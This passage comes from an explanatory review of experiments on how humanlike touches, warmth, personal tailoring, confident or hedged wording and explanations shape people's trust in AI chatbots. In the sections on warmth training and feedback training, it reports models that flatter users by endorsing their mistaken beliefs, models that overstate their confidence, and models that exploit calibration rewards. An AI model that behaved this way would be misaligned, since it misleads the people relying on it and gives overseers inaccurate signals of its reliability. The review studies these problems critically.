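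If seeming human did cause trust, though, with an effect as strong as those correlations, the complete set of features would have raised trust only slightly. It raised humanness by 0.35 standard deviations, so it would have raised cognitive trust by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.39) and affective trust by about 0.21 (0.35 × 0.59). The experiment could have missed effects this small when comparing one version of the adviser with another.

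People who found the adviser more humanlike saw slightly *more* risk in following its recommendation (a correlation of 0.10), which somewhat eases the worry about overtrust. The link was stronger among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance. Reani and colleagues also describe an opposite path, in which people who find the adviser more humanlike think it more competent and therefore see less risk. As with trust, these are correlations between ratings, and the experiment did not record whether anyone would have put money into the recommended investment.

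### Humanlike chatbots in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, offer a possible reason why style matters more than a name. They asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for about four minutes and then describe what had made it seem human or not. About a third (32.1%) mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24.4% mentioned how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, but 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when given a questionnaire item about it. People can evidently agree with a statement they would not have thought of themselves, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires about humanlike machines.

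The researchers built the features that users had mentioned into an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two things independently:

- **Presentation.** The machine-like chatbot had a robot emoji and replied quickly, in a neutral and consistent way. The humanlike one had a human emoji and a local name (Alex in English). It wrote informally, with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies.
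- **Sociability.** The chatbot either kept to facts and tasks or showed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

All participants knew that they were talking to an AI system, and the conversations were about everyday subjects such as food.

The most humanlike version scored 0.386 points higher than the least humanlike on a five-point scale of humanness (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Humanlike presentation alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. These sum to 0.385, nearly the same as the combined increase, so neither seems to strengthen or weaken the other's effect. Ratings rose on seven of the ten attributes in the questionnaire, but not detectably on the other three, which were intelligence, competence and consciousness.

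People also sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25). That chatbot wrote more too, although nobody had instructed it to, so part of the increase may come from people answering longer messages at greater length.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour by having participants play a trust game with the AI. Participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it, and real rewards depended on the outcome. They entrusted almost identical amounts to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). Because an experiment can miss a real effect if it is too small, the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations, and they could. With about 600 people in each group, a 95% interval extends only about 0.11 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so even a small effect on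 this measure is unlikely. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly in the pooled sample either.

The effects seemed to differ between countries. In Brazil, people who talked to humanlike versions were more willing to use the AI again and more likely to see it as a friend. They also wrote more and reported more trust. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but a factual manner made people less willing to use the AI again and less likely to see it as a friend, and it lowered their self-reported trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture, and suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

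These exploratory analyses provide only weak evidence. Each country had only about 100 people per version, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The country analysis compares three humanlike versions with the least humanlike chatbot on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant by chance. A significant result in Brazil and an insignificant one in Egypt also don't establish that the effect differs between the two countries, because that requires testing the difference directly.

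Even the version with both kinds of human features did not significantly raise humanness ratings in Japan, so the drop in trust there is hard to attribute to the chatbot seeming too human. The emojis, informal wording or varying delays may have annoyed people for other reasons.

### Whether a trust game measures trust in advice

In the usual trust game, a player sends some money to a partner, the money is multiplied before it arrives, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending a lot makes sense if the partner is likely to be fair, but the reason to accept a factual answer is that the source is likely to know it. A completely fair person may know nothing about drug interactions. Waytz and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list benevolence, integrity, predictability and competence as different meanings of trust.

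The null result in the game is good evidence that human touches did not make people expect more generous treatment from the chatbot, but it is weak evidence about factual advice. Participants did not have to accept or reject any advice in the conversations, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical questions, financial guidance or emotional support in a crisis.

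The competence ratings from the same experiment are more relevant. If people follow factual advice because they think the source is competent, a design that doesn't change perceived competence should have little effect on how often they follow it. The investment experiment supports the same conclusion, since human features did not detectably change cognitive trust there either. But this inference from ratings would miss any effect that doesn't depend on perceived competence, such as a reluctance to question or double-check someone who has been friendly.

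Both experiments also started from a system that already wrote fluent sentences. In the ten-country survey, almost 68% of people called an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, even though it had instructions not to pretend to be human. Adding a name to such a system may change little. Adding Iris to a 2014 car that did not speak at all was a bigger change, which may partly explain why Iris had a larger effect.

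### Warmth and tailoring when the AI gives advice

In the flood-barrier experiment described earlier, which does involve advice, warmth and tailoring each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, without detectably changing decisions. The warm assistant opened with praise for the question, such as "Great question". The tailored one said it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's background, then used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

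Yazan and colleagues found that warmth and tailoring each reduced persuasion when used alone, but an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one (3.6 points less, p = 0.285). They suggest that praise or personal references may reveal an intention to persuade, and that a personal reference may seem out of place in an otherwise neutral reply. They also note that tailoring made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which could have diluted the arguments. But length cannot explain the whole pattern, because tailoring added the same number of words to warm answers without making them less persuasive.

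Yazan and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. When they adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, so the evidence that these cues backfire is fragile. The results better support the weaker conclusion that neither cue made the assistant more persuasive. As with the GPT-4o chatbot, the plain version was not very plain, since participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint.

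Tailoring had a very different effect in an experiment on investment. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and rank them again. For some participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. For some, it connected its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their age, income, household or wish for security. The facts about the companies and the order of the argument stayed the same.

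Personal arguments made participants more likely to change their ranking. Of those who heard them, 59.2% did so, compared with 35.0% of the others. Those who heard them also moved further toward the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 instead of 0.98 on a scale where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no such effect. A larger share changed their ranking with a matched style (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the average move toward the AI's ranking was practically the same (1.22 with a matched style, 1.25 without).

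No ranking in this experiment was objectively correct, but the AI's personal arguments still gave no information about which ranking suited a participant. Rahman and colleagues rotated through all six possible rankings and assigned one to the AI regardless of who the participant was. An investor who heard that a company suited someone of their age and income would have heard an equally personal case for a different company if the rotation had come out differently.

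Participants who heard personal arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, although they did report that it had influenced them more. A trust questionnaire would therefore have missed the effect. It also did not appear in one behavioural measure, participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. Those ratings shifted toward the AI's favourite, relative to its least favourite, by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without. Personal arguments therefore changed how people ranked the companies but apparently not how strongly they felt about them.

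Tailoring may have worked here and not in the flood-barrier experiment because of the personal details it used. Someone's hobby has no bearing on whether a city needs a risk budget, but age and income affect which investments make sense, so a personal argument about shares looks like a reason. A listener can't easily tell that the AI would have found an equally good reason to recommend something else.

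### Speaking the user's dialect

A system can go further and adopt the language of the user's community. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested the effect of this on 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question they could accept an AI assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Every participant used two assistants, one that wrote in standard American English and one in the participant's own dialect or slang. The researchers had expected people to rely more on the assistant that used their dialect or slang.

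Speakers of African American English accepted suggestions slightly more often from the standard-English assistant (d = 0.12). They also trusted it more (d = 0.19) and found it less frustrating (d = 0.21). Speakers of queer slang also relied slightly more on the standard-English assistant, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.08, p = 0.09). They trusted the two assistants about equally, but felt a stronger social connection with the slang-using one (d = 0.23). This resembles the longer conversations in the six-country experiment, where a more sociable system also engaged people more without increasing their trust.

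Participants' comments help explain the result. Some enjoyed the familiar language, and one was pleased that the assistant called them "diva". Others found it forced or mocking, or objected to software imitating a community that its makers might not belong to. Several speakers of African American English associated the standard-English assistant with professionalism and reliability. Standard English may therefore be a trust cue itself, because people associate it with expertise even when the suggestion is the same.

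GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five raters recognised as the intended dialect. The results therefore apply to an imitation of a dialect, and a more convincing one might do better. The analysis covers only the participants who noticed the difference in language (399 of the 498 and 406 of the 487). It measures reliance by counting accepted suggestions, right or wrong, so a lower rate could mean less overreliance or more underreliance.

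### How training for warmth lowers accuracy

Most experiments on human touches try to vary only the presentation of the answers and keep their substance the same. In a real system the two may be hard to separate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write more warmly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the meaning, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then compared each retrained model with its original version on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

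The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After statistical adjustment for differences between tasks and models, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. An Oxford Internet Institute page with the same title as the paper (2026) gives an example. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

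The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question included an expression of sadness, and to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question. The tendency to endorse a user's mistaken view is called sycophancy. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed deference toward the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. Four of the five models scored about as well as before on standard knowledge tests, and all five did so on mathematical reasoning, so the training had not simply damaged them. In the most telling check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be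 warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not in every case.

All five models date from 2024, and their error rates no longer describe current systems. Ibrahim and colleagues show that warmth can lower accuracy, but they note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs, which might preserve both.

When the warm version of a model makes more errors than the original, warmth is evidence that an answer is less likely to be right. Suppose people use both versions equally often, and the original is wrong on 20% of questions and the warm version on 27%. Out of 200 answers, 100 from each version, 153 are right and 47 are wrong, so the odds that an answer is right are about 3.3 to 1. Among the 100 warm answers, 73 are right and 27 are wrong, which lowers the odds to about 2.7 to 1. A user who notices that an answer is warm should therefore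 trust it less, and is making a mistake if the warmth makes them trust it more.

The usual measures of reliance cannot detect the harm sycophancy does when a model endorses a user's mistake, because they are based on how often people switch when the AI disagrees with them. In the earlier worked example, a user and an AI disagree on 40 questions, of which the AI is right on 24 and the user on 10. A user who switches half the time gains 12 correct answers and loses 5, for a net gain of 7.

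Now suppose the user states their answer first, and training for warmth leads the AI to endorse the user's mistake on 11% of those 24 questions. That removes about 2.6 chances to correct an error. Even if warmth also raised the user's switching rate from 50% to 60%, the net gain would be 0.6 × (21.4 − 10), or about 6.8. The extra reliance would not make up for the lost corrections, even before counting any new mistakes the warm model made on questions the user had right.

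## Confident wording and expressions of doubt

A chatbot can give the same answer plainly or introduce it with "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists call a phrase that expresses how sure the speaker is an epistemic marker. Strengtheners such as "undoubtedly" express certainty, and weakeners such as "perhaps" express doubt.

Expressions of confidence or doubt differ from names, faces and friendly wording because they are claims about the answer itself. They are evidence of accuracy only if the model sounds more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it doesn't, they may still be unusually persuasive, because people have good reasons to associate confidence with knowledge.

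### Why listeners take confidence for knowledge

People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well when two people want the same thing. In three experiments described on the website beSpacific, pairs of participants discussed a target, such as a face or a geometric shape, and then tried to identify it. Only one member of each pair had strong information, and both had a financial stake in the decision. The experiments confirmed the heuristic. The effects were similar whether partners talked face to face or by computer, so words seem to matter more than gestures or tone.

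Following the more confident partner was sensible in this setting. Neither partner had anything to gain by bluffing, and each had some idea of how good their own information was, so a confident suggestion was more likely to be right.

Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy misleads people when a speaker is more confident than accurate. In the experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students assessed two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable they seemed.

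*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. It is sensible to look for this variation, since an adviser who sounds equally sure of everything doesn't help listeners spot the errors.

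A language model's wording comes from its training, and nothing guarantees that "I'm certain" will appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Some common training methods may even make this less likely.

### How training can reward certainty

Many developers refine their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often pick a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate one with hedges, because the confident answer looks more complete. The reward model learns this preference, so training steers the chatbot toward answers that sound confident.

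*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human choices that developers use to train models with human feedback. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured responses with high stated confidence, some much more than others. It also found that models trained with human feedback overstated their confidence on every dataset examined.

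A bias against doubt gives a model a reason to drop "I'm not sure" but not necessarily to add "I'm certain", so it should lead mostly to plain statements. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they asked nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any phrase expressing certainty or doubt.

Later training can also improve how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the models' internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they put into words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*,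 suggest another source of overconfident text, unrelated to raters. A model writes its explanation after settling on an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, which will tend to sound assertive.

Accuracy tests may add to the problem, as the title of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

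Developers can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *c*. The Brier score is the squared gap between *c* and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model receives one point for a right answer and loses its Brier score, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. Without the point for correctness, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

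*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit some combinations of rewards for accuracy and calibration, and discusses schemes that provably prevent this. It also describes rewards that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence. Models trained on these rewards tended to develop the corresponding bias, so developers can partly control how sure a model sounds.

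### A game that hides the answer

To measure how much people rely on wording alone, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 participants to play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw each question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose either to rely on the agent or to look up the answer later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty (a strengthener) or was a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt (a weakener).

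*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) develops this game into a general method for measuring reliance. Participants gain a point for relying on a right answer, lose one for relying on a wrong answer and score zero for looking the answer up. Each person plays with at least two agents that differ in one respect, so differences in how cautious people generally are don't affect the comparison. The phrases come from the output of real models, and the researchers sort them into strong, moderate (such as "I believe it's...") and weak.

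Participants cannot see the answer, so any difference in reliance must come from the wording or the setting. But real users do see the answer and sometimes know enough to reject it. Looking things up is also easier in the game than in real use, since participants only have to say they would do it, and their scores do not affect their pay.

In one experiment, two agents used the same 20 moderate phrases, but one mixed them with strong phrases and the other with weak ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when the more confident agent used them. This makes sense if people learn an agent's habits, because "I believe" would then sound less confident from an agent that often writes "I'm certain" than from one that usually writes "it could be". Participants also relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation, even when the wording was equally confident.

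Another experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. The greetings raised warmth ratings by 33% but reliance by only 1.7%, another case in which a humanlike cue changed impressions far more than behaviour. The paper's abstract reports a much larger difference in reliance, 30%, between people who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. This is only a correlation, like the link between humanness and trust in the financial-adviser experiment.

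### Strong wording in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) combined this measure of reliance with a measure of how often confident answers are wrong. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all released in 2024, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty, so that the models would use such expressions too.

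Three people per language then rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strong, and took the majority view. For the Llama models, they trained classifiers to imitate the raters. The raters' agreement was only fair to moderate, and they disagreed most about the line between moderate and strong.

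Across the five languages, 15.2% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39.2% for the larger Llama model and 49.0% for the smaller one. These error rates no longer describe current systems, but they illustrate how much the reliability of strongly worded answers can vary between models. GPT-4o was right on about 81% of the English questions overall and about 89% of those it answered in strong words, so strong wording raised the odds of a right answer from about 4 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The larger Llama model was right about 67% of the time overall and 64% of the time when it used strong words, so its strong wording was not evidence of accuracy.

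Next, Rathi and colleagues recruited people bilingual in English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each pairing. They left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak markers in it. Each participant played the trivia game with 30 questions in each of their two languages and saw strong, moderate, weak and plain openings. On average, participants relied on strong wording 65.4% of the time. They relied on plain statements even more, perhaps because people ordinarily state what they know without saying how sure they are.

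Rathi and colleagues then multiplied two rates to obtain what they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
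| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The risk was highest in Japanese because people relied more on strong wording, not because GPT-4o made more mistakes. The same bilingual speakers relied more on markers of every strength in Japanese than in English, including expressions of doubt. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak, in line with how often Japanese speakers hedge. Hedges used as routine politeness give less warning, so the additional hedging did not make people safer.

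Terranova and colleagues also asked between seven and ten speakers of each of seven languages how likely an AI seemed to think its answer was. Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to highly confident phrases than speakers of any other language. People can think a phrase expresses less certainty and still find it sure enough to act on, so this result is compatible with the high reliance in the Japanese version of the game. Even within a language, people read hedges loosely. On average, they gave each phrase a range of probabilities between 22 and 29 percentage points wide.

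The overreliance formula assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, as they must when they can't see the answers. Someone who could see them would probably reject some of the wrong ones, so the true risk may be lower. The formula also omits the plain statements on which people relied most, and it counts reliance on wrong answers but not unnecessary lookups of right ones. With 65.4% reliance and 15.2% errors, participants would rely on about 10 wrong answers out of 100 strongly worded ones and look up about 29 right ones. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much effort a lookup takes and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

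### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of doubt could reduce overreliance when people see full answers and can check them. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's output in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, so its 50% accuracy does not measure Copilot's ability.

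One group that used the AI saw no expressions of doubt. In a second group, half of the AI's answers opened with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so the AI expressed doubt about both right and wrong answers. The hedges therefore gave no evidence of accuracy, although they reduced people's reliance on the AI rather than raising it.

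| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with the AI that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again.

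A cue that gave no evidence of the AI's accuracy could raise users' accuracy here because people did better without the AI. The group with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, answered 74.2% of questions correctly, while the AI answered 50% correctly. As in the earlier worked example, when users are more accurate than the AI, anything that makes them switch to its answer less often improves their decisions.

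An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate the AI would have to be for this benefit to disappear. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points, from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random first-person hedges would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, which raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when it was right, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are uncertain because the overall differences in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers within these groups were not statistically significant.

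The gains exceeded the losses even though the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. One likely reason is that doubt led people to check the answers against better evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Some also wrote that uncertainty had prompted them to check. Hedges that give no information about accuracy can therefore still help, provided that users have access to a more reliable source.

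First-person hedges may also have made people more careful about the answers that had none. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for participants whose AI never expressed doubt. Both groups did much worse on these questions than people without the AI, who were right 64.7% of the time.

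### What users think a model knows

Kim and colleagues deliberately separated expressions of doubt from accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the two were connected. Their method starts with the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. These can be fairly good guides to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two models from 2023, answer multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and had a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions with short answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then selected 350 questions for each of the first two models and 336 for the third, spread across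 different levels of confidence. This selection included many hard questions, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly, PaLM2 50% and the small GPT-4o 63%.

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Of these participants, 122 saw the model's default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the model to write in one of nine styles, each combining one of three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with one of three lengths.

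Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare users' confidence with the model's. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by the confidence that a person or model gave them, took the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. An error of zero means perfect calibration. AUC, the measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

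| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Users, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
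| Users, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Users, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. When users misjudged the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the models' accuracy.

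The nine styles strongly affected users' confidence. It was higher with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest of the three with "I am not sure". The researchers spread the styles evenly across the questions, so at this stage the wording carried no information about accuracy.

Explanation length had its own effect on users' confidence. Users were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the shortest style gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in about nine words. The extra text did not help users recognise right answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with moderate statistical evidence for no difference. Length was therefore another trust cue, and anyone can add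 it to an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that users were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of quality.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording followed its confidence. They set two thresholds for each model and kept only the estimates users made after seeing the appropriate phrase. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept responses to "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, and responses to "I am sure" when it was above 0.75. Matching the wording to confidence closed about a third to two thirds of the gap in discrimination between users and models. It also reduced users' calibration error for all three models.

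No participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so these results do not show how people would adapt to one. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which probably overstates the improvement somewhat. However, when they averaged over all possible thresholds for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.649, well above the 0.589 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar improvements.

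Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording improved their judgments of the AI but did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of questions, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if someone has no better answer and no way to find one. Participants in the medical experiment could search the internet, which may be why expressions of doubt improved their decisions.

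### How closely newer models' wording follows their accuracy

Confident wording thus gives no evidence of accuracy when a model uses it regardless of whether its answers are right, as the researchers arranged in both experiments. But a model can also sound too sure overall and still sound surer when it is right. In the 2023 tests by Zhou and colleagues, only 53% of strongly worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of weakly worded ones. The strong wording was badly miscalibrated, but a user who had learned to discount it could still have used the difference to judge which answers were more likely to be correct.

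Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for a difference of this kind in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they generated further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all sentences containing a given marker.

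The meanings of the markers were fairly steady within one set of questions, but less so across sets. If a user learned how confident GPT-5 was when it wrote "likely" on one set, their estimate of its confidence would be off by about 11 percentage points on average for new questions from that set, and by about 26 points for a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were lower, at 8 and 12 points, but its internal confidence hardly differed between markers, so a user could learn little from which one it chose.

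Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between sentences with and without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. For these two models, the presence of a hedge is therefore much more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

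A model can have high internal confidence and still be inaccurate, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. Still, Liu and Cohan found that wrong answers generally contained markers associated with lower confidence, so the wording gives some information about accuracy. But they had instructed the models to use a marker when uncertain, and a model without that instruction may express doubt less often.

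Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the models assigned to the options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and last the percentages that the models stated in their answers. Calibration was generally better in English than in the other languages, and larger models did better than smaller ones. When a smaller group of models answered questions without options, the hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, so a reader who relied on them would have been badly misled about how often the models were right.

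The confidence that larger commercial models state can also be a poor guide to their accuracy. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (−0.09) or Gemini 2.5 (−0.07). The published p-value for ChatGPT-5 implies a sample of about 90 questions, which is too few to rule out a weak positive correlation.

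In a trivia experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet were all better than human participants at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, although ChatGPT and Gemini were overconfident. The human participants' confidence in individual answers was close to random as a predictor of whether those answers were right.

Even a well-calibrated expression of confidence helps only if users act on it, which they may not always do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The quality of the AI's explanation changed how much its confidence mattered.

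## Explanations and source links that nobody checks

When a model writes "I'm certain", it gives the user nothing to check. An explanation gives the user reasoning to follow, and a source link gives them a page to open. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many add links. Both can be good evidence that an answer is accurate, but only if the user reads them.

### Evidence and decoration

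Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people a chatbot reply claiming that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The reply supported this with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers who compare the figures can reject the answer, because Brazil has just under half of the continent's population. But those who notice only that the reply contains figures may trust it more without checking whether they support the claim.

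When an AI system explains every answer, the presence of an explanation doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The content of the explanation can help if faulty reasoning appears more often with wrong answers.

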